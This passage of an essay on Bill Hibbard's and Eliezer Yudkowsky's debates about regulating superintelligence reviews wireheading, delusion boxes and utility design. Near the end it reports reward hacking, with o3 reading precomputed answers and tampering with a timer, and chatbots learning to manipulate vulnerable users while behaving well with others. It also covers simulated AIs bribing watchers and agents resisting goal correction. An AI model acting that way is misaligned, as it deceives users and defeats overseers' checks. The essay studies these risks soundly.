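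Hibbard accepted more of this list than he admitted. He changed the subject when he responded to the point about rapid self-improvement, and two weeks later he said he expected a soft takeoff, which is most of what Yudkowsky had attributed to him. Hibbard was right that he had never called safe AI easy, but his plan requires builders to be able to give a machine a particular goal when ordered to, and Yudkowsky doubted that anybody yet could.

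The last assumption includes a drawback that Hibbard did not address, which is that regulation might make a project less competent. The public would then have to weigh a fairer AI against a smaller chance of getting one that works. For example, suppose an unregulated project has a 30% chance of making its AI do what the builders intend, and a regulated one has a 20% chance but always intends to serve everybody. Regulation is then the better choice if the chance that unregulated builders would intend to serve everybody is below two-thirds. Yudkowsky and Hibbard therefore disagreed about builders' intentions as well as about the technology. Yudkowsky thought nearly all competent builders would intend to serve everybody, while Hibbard thought companies and governments would do so only under compulsion.

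### How long would governments have?

On 26 May, Hibbard replied at length to Yudkowsky and the other critics. He began with Goertzel's point that only a soft takeoff leaves time for regulation. Goertzel thought the Institute was mostly discussing a hard takeoff and Hibbard a soft one.

Regulation can shape the singularity only if a working law is in place first. Hibbard expected "years or even decades" between the first visibly intelligent machine and the singularity, but he did not estimate how long it would take to get from public alarm to a working law.

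The European Union's AI Act provides one. The table counts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when many people first saw a machine that surprised them. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, it uses the later dates that the EU adopted in 2026, as The National Law Review reported that July in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT's release |
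|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 19 months before |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 26 |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 |
| Commission can fine those developers | August 2026 | 44 |
| Duties begin for high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | 60 and 68 |

The rules for general-purpose models are the closest to what Hibbard wanted. The Commission's 2021 proposal had none, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Even though the EU already had a bill under discussion when ChatGPT was released, it took nearly four more years until the Commission could fine anyone for breaking these rules. A law on this timetable would be fast enough for a soft takeoff that lasts decades, but too late for a hard takeoff or for a soft one that lasts three years,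 which is still within Hibbard's own forecast.

Hibbard made the timing problem worse by advising governments to leave AI alone until it showed real intelligence. Governments could instead pass a law early and have its duties begin only when a machine reaches some level of ability. In *Slow-fast singularity*, a 2008 message to SL4, Stuart considered a simple set of instructions that governments could legislate for and that an AI could keep as it became more intelligent. He had in mind a singularity that starts slowly and then speeds up, which at first nobody could tell apart from a slow one.

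Governments can stop a machine faster than they can regulate it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT four months after its release, using a law it already had. A comment under the blog post *what i think if not why* made a similar point about takeoff, that if an AI took two years to rise and became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Emergency powers might be enough for that, but Hibbard's plan required officials to inspect designs and agree on what goals a machine should have.

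The disagreement over takeoff continued after the 2003 argument. The economist Robin Hanson debated it at length with Yudkowsky and colleagues in 2008. Hanson expected progress to be spread across many firms, while Yudkowsky thought a single project could get far ahead of everyone else.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

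Machines now do much of the work of improving machines, as Yudkowsky expected, but this has not yet produced a sudden jump. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that its index of the best models' capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If ChatGPT counts as the first visibly intelligent machine, Hibbard was right that the next stage would take years. However, a steady trend so far does not rule out the slow start and fast finish that Stuart described.

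### The quarrel over democracy

The argument turned bitter in late May, after Hibbard answered Yudkowsky with his draft regulation. Yudkowsky thought machines built to that rule would kill everyone, and he took the draft as evidence of what democratic politics would produce. He wrote that democracy gives people "the illusion of infallibility". He considered Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He also argued that democracy had "known bugs" and that people filled with "the holy indignation of the voters" would lack the humility to survive the singularity.

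Hibbard answered Yudkowsky the next morning and thanked him for his honesty. He wrote that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. He later added a note to his critique, accusing the Institute of a contempt for democracy based on contempt for the general public. This reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always cause misery when they get power.

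Hibbard linked to two messages as evidence, one from Yudkowsky and one that Samantha Atkins had sent eight days earlier. Atkins wrote that the vast majority of Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. She objected to trusting the public with AI and to the belief that the public should have authority over it at all. Hibbard's charge fits her message well, but she did not claim to speak for the Institute.

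The charge fits Yudkowsky less well. In his message he criticised the competence of Congress, and legislators do sometimes vote on things they do not understand, as when the Indiana House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill in 1897 that implied a wrong value for pi. Yudkowsky also wanted an AI that represented the whole species, a larger group than any electorate. He did not trust ordinary people's judgement about how to protect their interests, but he didn't think those interests counted for less.

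Hibbard had not claimed that voters are always right. When Yudkowsky remarked that history also teaches the danger of trusting governments, Hibbard replied "Absolutely". He argued for democracy on the grounds of consent and the need to keep powerful people in check. An engineer can know better than Congress whether a design will work, but that knowledge gives the engineer no special authority to decide who should benefit from it. Yudkowsky thought the technical question would settle almost everything, so he saw little left for voters to decide.

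### An AI designed to prevent the fight

A year later Yudkowsky had a more detailed plan for representing humanity, which Hibbard and others called Collective Volition. In the essay now titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together".

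Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would have chosen if he had known the facts. The AI would make far more ambitious predictions of this kind for everybody and look for wishes that agree. It would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky explained on SL4 that June that the AI should predict what such an improved humanity would decide, which is broader than what it would want. He worried that an AI built just to satisfy people's wants might alter people to make their wants easy to satisfy.

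One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid creating "a motive for modern-day humans to fight" over the design. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Other people would not want the programmers to listen to Dennis, but they could not ask for the world themselves, because Yudkowsky would delete their names from any advice they gave him. He then imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They might ask what advice they would give an atheist American building the same machine. They could not expect him to accept "obey the Qur'an", so they would have to tell him to consult everybody's considered wishes, and then they should follow that advice themselves. This reasoning is close to Rawls's veil of ignorance.

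The essay is less confident than the 2003 message. Yudkowsky sets aside every project run by someone like Dennis and every project without the moral caution to doubt itself. He asks whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and answers "I honestly don't know". The projects he sets aside include the companies and governments that worried Hibbard, but Yudkowsky could ignore them because he expected them to fail at the technical problem and destroy the world whatever they intended.

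Collective Volition would not remove every motive to fight, even among skilled builders. Ten evenly matched groups might each value ruling the world at 100, losing at 0 and Collective Volition at 60. Each would have a 10% chance of winning a fight, so fighting would be worth 10 on average, and all ten should agree to Collective Volition. But if one group's chance of winning rose to 70%, fighting would be worth 70 to it, and it would have a reason to break the agreement. Someone would then have to enforce the agreement, which Hibbard wanted governments to do.

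Yudkowsky thought direct votes were a bad idea for now because people's decisions often conflict with what they would want on reflection. He thought this conflict would shrink as people became wiser, until their votes could decide the outcome. In Hibbard's plan, people would instead vote before the machine existed, while they could still affect what it became.

### Hibbard's 2005 critique

Hibbard returned to the subject in December 2005 and called the new theory an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined words such as "valid" and "good". He objected that it still included advice to ignore politics but no advice on what to do instead. He inferred that the Institute really planned to build the first AI itself. Success seemed unlikely to him because its competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

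He thought winning the race would not have helped the Institute anyway, because the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicised it. He cited as a precedent George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee who received a secrecy order after applying for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The case only partly supports him, because the government withdrew the order within months, after public protest, and research on encryption spread widely. But a superintelligence would be worth far more to a government than one encryption device, so officials might resist such protest much longer.

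Hibbard also asked what would happen if humanity's wishes did not agree. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to shut down safely in that case. Hibbard's best objection was that this would not stop somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method. If a cautious project gives up, less cautious ones can continue unless a government has stopped them too.

Some of his other objections are poor. He argued that humanity's wishes could hardly converge while the laws of physics remain unsettled, but people can agree that they dislike slavery without knowing all of physics. He accused Yudkowsky of planning a "final" state for humanity, although the essay calls the plan a starting point that humanity could replace. He also cited Gödel's theorem against the Institute's hope of proving mathematically that an AI would keep its goal. The theorem shows that a consistent formal system rich enough for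 arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, but it doesn't show that the statement the Institute hoped to prove would be one of them.

Hibbard noticed that his plan and Yudkowsky's had become similar. In both, a machine would look ahead, combine what is good for all humans and give extra weight to avoiding harm. But Hibbard wanted the machine to keep responding to living people as they changed, whereas he understood Yudkowsky's machine to calculate humanity's wishes in advance. Hibbard's politics depended on living people being able to complain when a prediction about them was wrong.

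### Did the Institute mean to act before governments could?

Hibbard raised the matter again in May 2006, shortly before the Singularity Summit at Stanford University. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that the programme had no speaker in favour of regulating intelligent machines, though it did include the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who wanted to ban the new technologies. He suggested inviting James Hughes, and also the Dalai Lama, as an ethical leader interested in technology. Hughes replied the same day, agreeing that people discussing superintelligence had paid too little attention to regulation.

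After another reader advised him to submit questions to the Summit, Hibbard sent his question about whether the Institute meant to build its AI first and take over the world before governments could react.

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay already contained much of the answer. In its plan, the Institute finds the money and people, solves the technical problems and starts a superintelligence before anyone else creates one that merely improves itself. The plan does not include asking any government for permission. Yudkowsky would have objected to the phrase "take over the world", because the AI was supposed to carry out humanity's wishes and the programmers would get no extra votes. But the programmers would choose how to work out those wishes, and he admitted that their choice could have a huge effect on humanity's future. Hibbard's question was fair, though he thought the plan very unlikely to succeed.

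He was right about that. Nobody at the Institute ever built an advanced AI, and companies own the largest machines. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, first. According to figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned early in 2026 to spend about $725 billion on capital investment that year, which would buy 145 of Hibbard's $5 billion computers.

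OpenAI's history also supports what he wrote about researchers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity, then needed billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors to pay for computers. In 2025 it turned its business into a for-profit corporation, although the non-profit kept a stake and formal control.

Hibbard foresaw who would own these computers, and their use also supports Yudkowsky's warning. Yudkowsky predicted in 2003 that people without a real understanding of AI might create it with "truly insane amounts of computing power". Developers have since used such amounts on neural networks whose goals they cannot reliably identify.

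### MIRI turns to governments

The Institute, now MIRI, has since come to advocate government action. In a March 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and to limit the computing power that anyone, including armies, could use for training. They would lower the limit as programs became more efficient. Malo Bourgon (2024), MIRI's chief executive, explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the organisation now prioritised policy and public communication because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

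In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for an international ban, and the campaign around the book urges people to contact their elected representatives. Hibbard had recommended this public pressure on Congress, which MIRI's founder once thought incapable of understanding the problem. MIRI changed its mind more about what it needed from governments than about their wisdom, since officials don't have to understand how to make a machine friendly to stop people from building it.

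Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the size at which European law presumes systemic risk. Members would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them together reach roughly thirty times the limit Hibbard preferred. The draft also includes methods he proposed, including control of chips and international inspection.

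But MIRI's purpose is closer to Bill Joy's ban than to Hibbard's regulation. Hibbard wanted a superintelligence built soon after machines became capable of it, under democratic control and with everyone's happiness as its goal. MIRI wants nobody, including democratic governments, to build one until people know how to do it safely. Yudkowsky already leaned this way in 2003, when he told Hibbard that he would prohibit Hibbard's kind of AI if he were in the habit of passing regulations.

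Before his dispute with Hibbard, Yudkowsky asked someone who wanted to outlaw AI, nanotechnology and the copying of minds into computers what success would look like, and where humanity would be once the dangerous period had passed. Supporters of MIRI's ban now have to answer the same question. Yudkowsky's favourite answer is to use the time gained to make some humans much more intelligent, so that they can solve the problem. Hibbard's greatest fear had been the use of genetic engineering to increase human intelligence.

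## Would machines built to value human happiness have been safe?

Hibbard's law would have given every powerful learning machine the same goal, human happiness. If that goal turned out to be dangerous, strict enforcement would have put the danger into every licensed machine and outlawed any design that avoided it. Companies choosing their own goals for their machines would at least have made different mistakes from one another. His political programme therefore depended on the technical claim that a machine rewarded for making people happy would be safe.

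Hibbard's claim that machines built to value human happiness would be safe was probably wrong. He himself concluded in 2012 that such a machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He never accepted the more famous objection that it would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, and people in AI safety still argue about it.

### A reward for making people happy

In his 2001 column, Hibbard proposed building the machine in two stages. "Relatively simple machines" would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then wire the recogniser into a more intelligent machine to supply its reward, which would be positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. The machine would also learn to predict happiness, and its predictions would count towards the reward. For example, it could cheer up a lonely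 man tonight by showing him comedies, but it would earn more reward by helping him find friends if it predicted that they would keep him happy for years.

Hibbard's model for the machine was a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. He warned against telling the machine to maximise average happiness, because it could do that by causing the deaths of unhappy people. If one person's happiness is 9 and another's is 1, the average is 5, and it rises to 9 when the second person dies.

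He also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own. Even a liking for human company might lead it to force itself on people who wanted to be alone, so he suggested rewarding the machine when people wanted its company. But that reward would also give it a reason to make itself hard to leave.

### Life satisfaction, the least happy and the dead

By 2005 Hibbard had refined the goal to long-term life satisfaction, with a discount rate that gave later rewards heavy weight. He based this on the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's argument that people find happiness through a purpose outside their own pleasure rather than by chasing pleasure. Hibbard considered writing a formula for human well-being, but thought that letting each person express their own well-being respected their freedom more.

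Hibbard took from Rawls the rule that machines should do the most for the least happy. He thought this would stop a majority from oppressing a minority for its own satisfaction. He also wanted machines to keep counting people after they died, as maximally unhappy. If that level is 0, the second person's death in the example above lowers the average from 5 to 4.5.

These two rules conflict. If the machine's only goal is to raise the lowest score, a single dead person's score will always be the lowest, and helping the living will never raise it. Hibbard noticed the same problem with living people who could not be consoled and said that designers should avoid it, but he did not apply the point to the dead. By 2006 he was using a milder rule that gives unhappy people extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

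His last refinement was to let the recogniser keep learning. In a 2004 paper that Hibbard later quoted to Yudkowsky, he described two sets of learning processes. One would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognised as human. The other would learn how to behave, rewarded by the happiness the first set detected. He expected technology to change human bodies and minds, and a recogniser trained only once, on the faces of 2001, might not count someone who had moved into a machine as human.

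### Mannequins and smiley faces

In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that tiny smiling mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's draft rule, and added that the failure would stay hidden. The machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the physical ability to replace people, or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. A regulator's inspections would therefore miss the problem until the machine was too powerful to stop.

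Hibbard answered with the example of a baby, which starts by valuing warmth, milk and smiles and grows to love its mother as it learns more. He said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that this had never made him want to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard also had the sympathy, loyalty and guilt that he thought evolution had given people. His machine would have had only the reward for happiness, so his marriage is weak evidence about what the machine would do.

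Yudkowsky used a new version of the objection in a 2006 draft chapter on AI for a book about global catastrophes. He quoted the 2001 column and asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" He also told a story about researchers who trained a neural network for the US Army to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network seemed to do well, but the researchers discovered that it was telling cloudy days from sunny ones, because they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days. Networks do make mistakes of this kind, but this story may never have happened. Gwern Branwen collected many versions of it for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no good evidence for any of them.

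### The exchange of June 2006

Hibbard objected on 5 June that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network and that a superintelligence would not confuse a smiley face with a person. He also said that Yudkowsky should criticise his newer work.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that the problem was general. People call a machine stupid when it misses the outcome they had in mind, but the machine has only the goal its code gives it. He wrote that nobody hands the AI its code to check for mistakes, because "The AI *is* the code". He argued that a young AI cannot cover the galaxy with smiley faces, so its builders have no chance to mark that outcome as wrong. Once it can, their "frantic frowns" are outweighed by a vast number of tiny smiles. He said he had quoted the 2001 column because he wanted a peer-reviewed source, though the column had appeared in a graphics newsletter.

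Hibbard now rejected the fixed recogniser, though he was not sure it would inevitably fail. He asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness, and asked him to test his answer on a strong example. In that example, a machine would recognise emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning how to do so, count the dead as Hibbard had proposed, and understand what gave each person lasting happiness. Yudkowsky compared these improvements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

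On 12 June Yudkowsky gave his fullest argument, which depends on the difference between telling things apart and sorting them the way somebody wants. He imagined training a machine on 15 pictures, with three of human smiles marked as positive and twelve of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as negative. The machine then develops further and is shown 18 new pictures, including two of human smiles and three of smiley faces. It can easily distinguish a smiley face from a human smile. But "a smiling human" and "anything with a smile on it" both fit all 15 training pictures, and nothing in the new pictures indicates which rule the trainers meant. More computing power doesn't help, because the missing information is what the trainers intended.

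Hibbard replied three days later that people constantly rely on agreeing about categories, and that hardly anybody would call a molecular smiley face a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. Yudkowsky had already objected that tiny molecular speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" would supply agreement just as the smiley faces would supply smiles.

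Summarizing the dispute in *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. He thought Yudkowsky had contradicted himself by assuming an AI that was smart enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

### Recognising happiness, pursuing it and choosing it

One of several points the two men disagreed on was whether a machine can recognise human happiness. Hibbard had the stronger argument here, at least for a highly intelligent machine. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he called the Institute "overly pessimistic" about machines learning human values, since people are good at learning the values of those they have been close to for a long time. Muehlhauser was not sure how much they disagreed, because Collective Volition would also start with an AI that learned people's values.

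A machine could understand what its builders meant by happiness and still pursue whatever its reward measured, just as people know that sex feels good because it leads to children and still use contraception. For the same reason, Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails when applied to his 2001 design. There, the designers finish a relatively simple recogniser before they build the intelligent part. The intelligent part could know that a figurine is not a person but that the recogniser will count it as one, and so make figurines. His 2004 design is harder to fool because the recogniser keeps learning, but its reward is still a signal of agreement that a powerful machine could fake.

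A machine that recognised happiness perfectly and pursued it faithfully might still have the wrong goal. Hibbard objected to a future in which superior minds keep ordinary people comfortable but give them no say. A machine built to value life satisfaction would have no reason to avoid that future if the people in it were satisfied. Hibbard could reply that people who care about freedom would not be satisfied without it, but this protects them only while they care about it, and the machine might be able to change that.

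### What Hibbard conceded in 2012

Hibbard (2012) reached the same conclusion six years after the exchange. In a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he admitted that his AI would "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy. Suppose a woman needs friends, health and interesting work to be satisfied. A machine could spend decades helping her get them, or it could alter her brain so that an empty room satisfied her. Altering her brain would take less effort, work more reliably and score at least as well.

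None of his refinements prevents this. The altered woman is alive, human and satisfied in the long term, and she is no longer among the least happy. Continual relearning makes the problem worse, because the recogniser learns from people the machine has already altered.

Hibbard wrote that he had made the error in his 2001, 2004 and 2008 publications. It therefore affects the social contract he proposed for enlarged minds as well as the design of machines. A person required to value everyone's life satisfaction in return for a superior brain would have the same reason as a machine to make everyone easy to satisfy.

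Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument and called it "moot" now that he had admitted a different error. The errors do differ, because the smiley-face machine misidentifies happiness, while the machine in the note identifies it correctly but produces it in a horrible way. But Yudkowsky had warned about the second error too. In 2003 he said that a drug would satisfy Hibbard's rule, and in 2004 he worried that an AI built to satisfy people's wants might alter the wants. Hibbard credited the problem to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, and to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey.

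### The delusion box

A machine rewarded for what it observes can take the even easier option of altering its own observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described this in 2011 using an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent choose its own sensory inputs. The box is a formal version of wireheading, a term that comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected to eat in order to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains.

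Ring and Orseau argued that an agent rewarded through its observations would use the box. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 and the agent earns 0.875 on average by honest work. If the agent is 90% sure that the box exists, its expected reward from trying to use it is at least 0.9. Its expected reward from honest work is at most 0.8875, which assumes it earns 1 in the 10% of cases where there is no box. The agent can explore until it is sure enough to prefer the box.

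Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed solving this by having the agent apply its utility function to its model of the world instead of to its observations. A utility function scores how good each possible course of events is, here from 0 to 1. He used his dogs as an example. He couldn't see or hear them, but he was content because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. Covering his eyes with pictures of happy dogs would not have improved his estimate of how they were doing.

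The agent first needs a model. It looks for the program *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations:

λ(*h*) = the *q* that maximises *P*(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*)

*P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would have produced that history. ρ(*q*) is the program's probability before any evidence, which Hibbard sets at 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves it. Suppose the agent has seen 1, 0, 1. A program that produces 1 with probability 0.8 would produce this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a fair coin would with probability 0.125. If the first program is one bit longer, the agent chooses the fair coin. After 100 observations with 80 ones, the longer program gives the history more than 200 million times the probability that the fair coin does, so the agent chooses the longer program.

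The agent then scores the history by what the model implies about the world:

*u*(*h*) = the sum over all *z* of *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *U*(*h*, *z*)

Here *z* is one possible sequence of hidden states of the world, and *U* is the score the agent would give if it knew that *z* had happened. The agent cannot see *z*, so it averages *U* over the possible sequences, weighting each by its probability.

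One of Hibbard's two examples amounts to guessing a coin that is tossed again every fourth step. The agent scores 1 if its guess matches the coin on the next step and 0 otherwise. An agent that watches the coin is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. An agent that always uses a delusion box never learns how the coin landed, so it averages 0.5. Hibbard calculated both averages. It follows from the same set-up that an agent that scores its observations would average 1 with the box, because it can make the box show whatever it guessed.

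| What the agent scores | Watches the coin | Always uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Its observations | 0.875 | 1 |
| The coin, according to its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent that scores the coin therefore has a reason to keep looking, but it needs to look only once after each toss and could use the box on the other three steps without losing anything. Hibbard acknowledged a related limit, that in a world without chance, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. He also said that he had given examples and had not proved anything about a broad class of agents.

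A limit that matters more for Hibbard's political purposes is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They must therefore describe what they care about and rely on the agent to find it in the model later. In one of his examples, the function scores 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent has to work out which parts of its model represent John Smith and his health. Yudkowsky's 15 pictures are about this step, and Hibbard assumed that suitable algorithms for it would exist.

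He also proved that an agent would not choose to change its utility function if it discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing outside it can read or rewrite its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges every change by its present function, and a different function looks worse by that standard. The proof applies to bad goals as well as good ones, so a legislature that discovered a mistake in a mandated goal could not count on the machines to accept the correction.

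In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter examined Hibbard's result and agreed that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world inside its model. But they pointed out that an agent still learning what to value might shift the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy. Hibbard's answer to the 2012 error relied on an agent that learns what people value, so it needed some protection against this.

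### Asking people about futures they have not seen

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), which won the Institute's prize, Hibbard tried to stop the machine from altering people, creating new people who are easier to please, and taking resources that humans need. He no longer wanted designers to define happiness. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had drawn on psychology to argue that people cannot write down their own values accurately. Hibbard compared the problem to translation, where programs that learn from large amounts of real text had beaten programs that follow linguists' rules.

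A machine has to be powerful to learn human values, but it cannot be safe without knowing them. Hibbard proposed splitting the machine into two agents. The first only observes and builds a model of the world that includes every person's values. It learns these values from conversations that many separate AIs of about human ability hold with people on its behalf. It then reports the model and stops. Hibbard proved that it has no reason to do anything else, because its score depends on how well the model explains observations it has already collected. The scheme assumes that somebody has already made human-level AIs safe.

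The second agent uses the model to act. To evaluate a possible future, it simulates each living person as they are now and has the simulated person explore that future and score it between 0 and 1. If the agent plans to make the woman in the earlier example content with an empty room, her present self scores that future, and she would presumably hate it. The agent also counts only people who were alive when its designers switched it on, so it gains nothing by creating new ones who are easy to please.

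It combines the scores as follows, where *n* is the number of people and *s* is each person's score:

*U* = the sum over all people of *f*(*s*) / *n*

The function *f* rises more steeply at low scores, so that helping the worst off counts for more. Hibbard did not choose a particular *f*, but *f*(*s*) = *s*(3 − *s*)/2 meets his conditions. Raising someone's score from 0.1 to 0.2 then adds 0.135 to the sum, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065.

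This protects minorities less than his 2005 rule did. If 100 people all give a score of 0.5, then under the same *f* the agent prefers a plan that pushes one of them down to 0 and raises the other 99 to 0.51, because the loss is 0.625 and the gain is 0.985. A steeper *f* would block this trade, but whichever *f* the designers choose, a large enough majority can outweigh one person's ruin.

The political decision is now who goes on the list of people. The designers write the list, and everyone on it counts equally. A dictator could use the same mathematics with only one name on the list. The first agent would also need a detailed model of every person's mind, which Hibbard feared Google would acquire. Whoever held that model could use it to persuade people as easily as to serve them, so the design would need the public control he had always asked for.

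Judging the future by present values is also a problem, because a machine built in 1800 would have learned from many people who accepted slavery. Hibbard wanted the agent to keep learning a new model, and he suggested that the list of humans might be updated, with the people already on it deciding who else was human. But an agent that follows people's present values has a reason to influence what it will learn from them later. Hibbard worked on this conflict over the next few years and claimed in 2015 that agents that model themselves could avoid it.

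Hibbard was proud of the 2012 paper and thought people had forgotten it. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he welcomed a book by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, as a vindication. Like Hibbard, Russell wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but he puts more emphasis on keeping the machine uncertain about what those preferences are, so that it has a reason to let people correct it or switch it off.

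### Rehearsing a design before building it

Hibbard's second paper at the same conference, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), proposed a more practical idea for regulators, which was to run a planned AI inside a simulated world and look at the future it created there. The simulation would show the future that the AI expected to score best, and would not have to predict the real future accurately. If the simulated future contained contented people in empty rooms, the designers would find out before they built anything. Hibbard imagined a cross between Google Earth and Vis5D, his old weather program, in which users could travel through the simulated world and compare several runs side by side.

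An AI in a simulation might try to bribe the people watching it by offering to work for them in the real world. Hibbard therefore wanted the AI's utility to be zero after the simulation's end date and nobody to look at the simulation until it had finished, so that by the time anyone saw a bribe, the AI would have nothing left to gain. He did not claim to have settled these questions completely.

He thought the greatest risk was that users might be tempted to modify the system to act for them in the real world. He ended the paper with the concern he had started with in 2001, that people would use AI as a tool in military and economic competition and give it motives hostile to some humans. He hoped that seeing the long-term consequences might restrain them. But the simulation would be just as useful to a company checking that its AI would defeat a competitor.

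### What language models have changed

Modern chatbots have revived the smiley-face dispute because they can tell a smiley face from a happy person. Asked whether a family would be better off as smiling dolls, a chatbot says no and gives sensible reasons. Hibbard predicted that machines would learn what people mean, while Yudkowsky predicted that a network "the size of a planet" would make the same mistake as a small one if it had the same examples. The two predictions are compatible, because language models learn from far more than 15 pictures. They also learn from the great deal that people have written about happiness, which supplies much of the information missing from Yudkowsky's example.

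Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make people more optimistic, because GPT-4 could already judge outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. Builders therefore had something close to a working description of human values well before superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, had made that argument ten years earlier in *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. The 2006 messages partly support them, because Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from smiles. But he also spent much of the exchange arguing that it is hard to teach a machine the right category, which has turned out to be easier than he suggested.

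Using even a good judge as a reward is risky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model in place of human judges, trained other models to imitate its scores, and then trained a language model to get high scores from the imitations. At first the original judge's scores rose too, but with further training they fell while the imitation's scores kept rising. Larger imitations reduced the problem, as Hibbard would have expected, but did not eliminate it.

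Researchers have also caught models pursuing a reward that the models could recognise was not what people wanted. They call this reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, gives several examples. In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program faster. The model found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether this sort of behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. So a machine can recognise the intended goal and still pursue the score. Hibbard's 2006 charge of contradiction did not address that possibility, because it concerned only whether the machine could tell a smiley face from a person.

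Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the closest test of Hibbard's original proposal in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The chatbots learned to manipulate these users, sometimes by encouraging a drug addiction. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, someone checking 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

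## What did he propose after 2008 to keep AI under public control?

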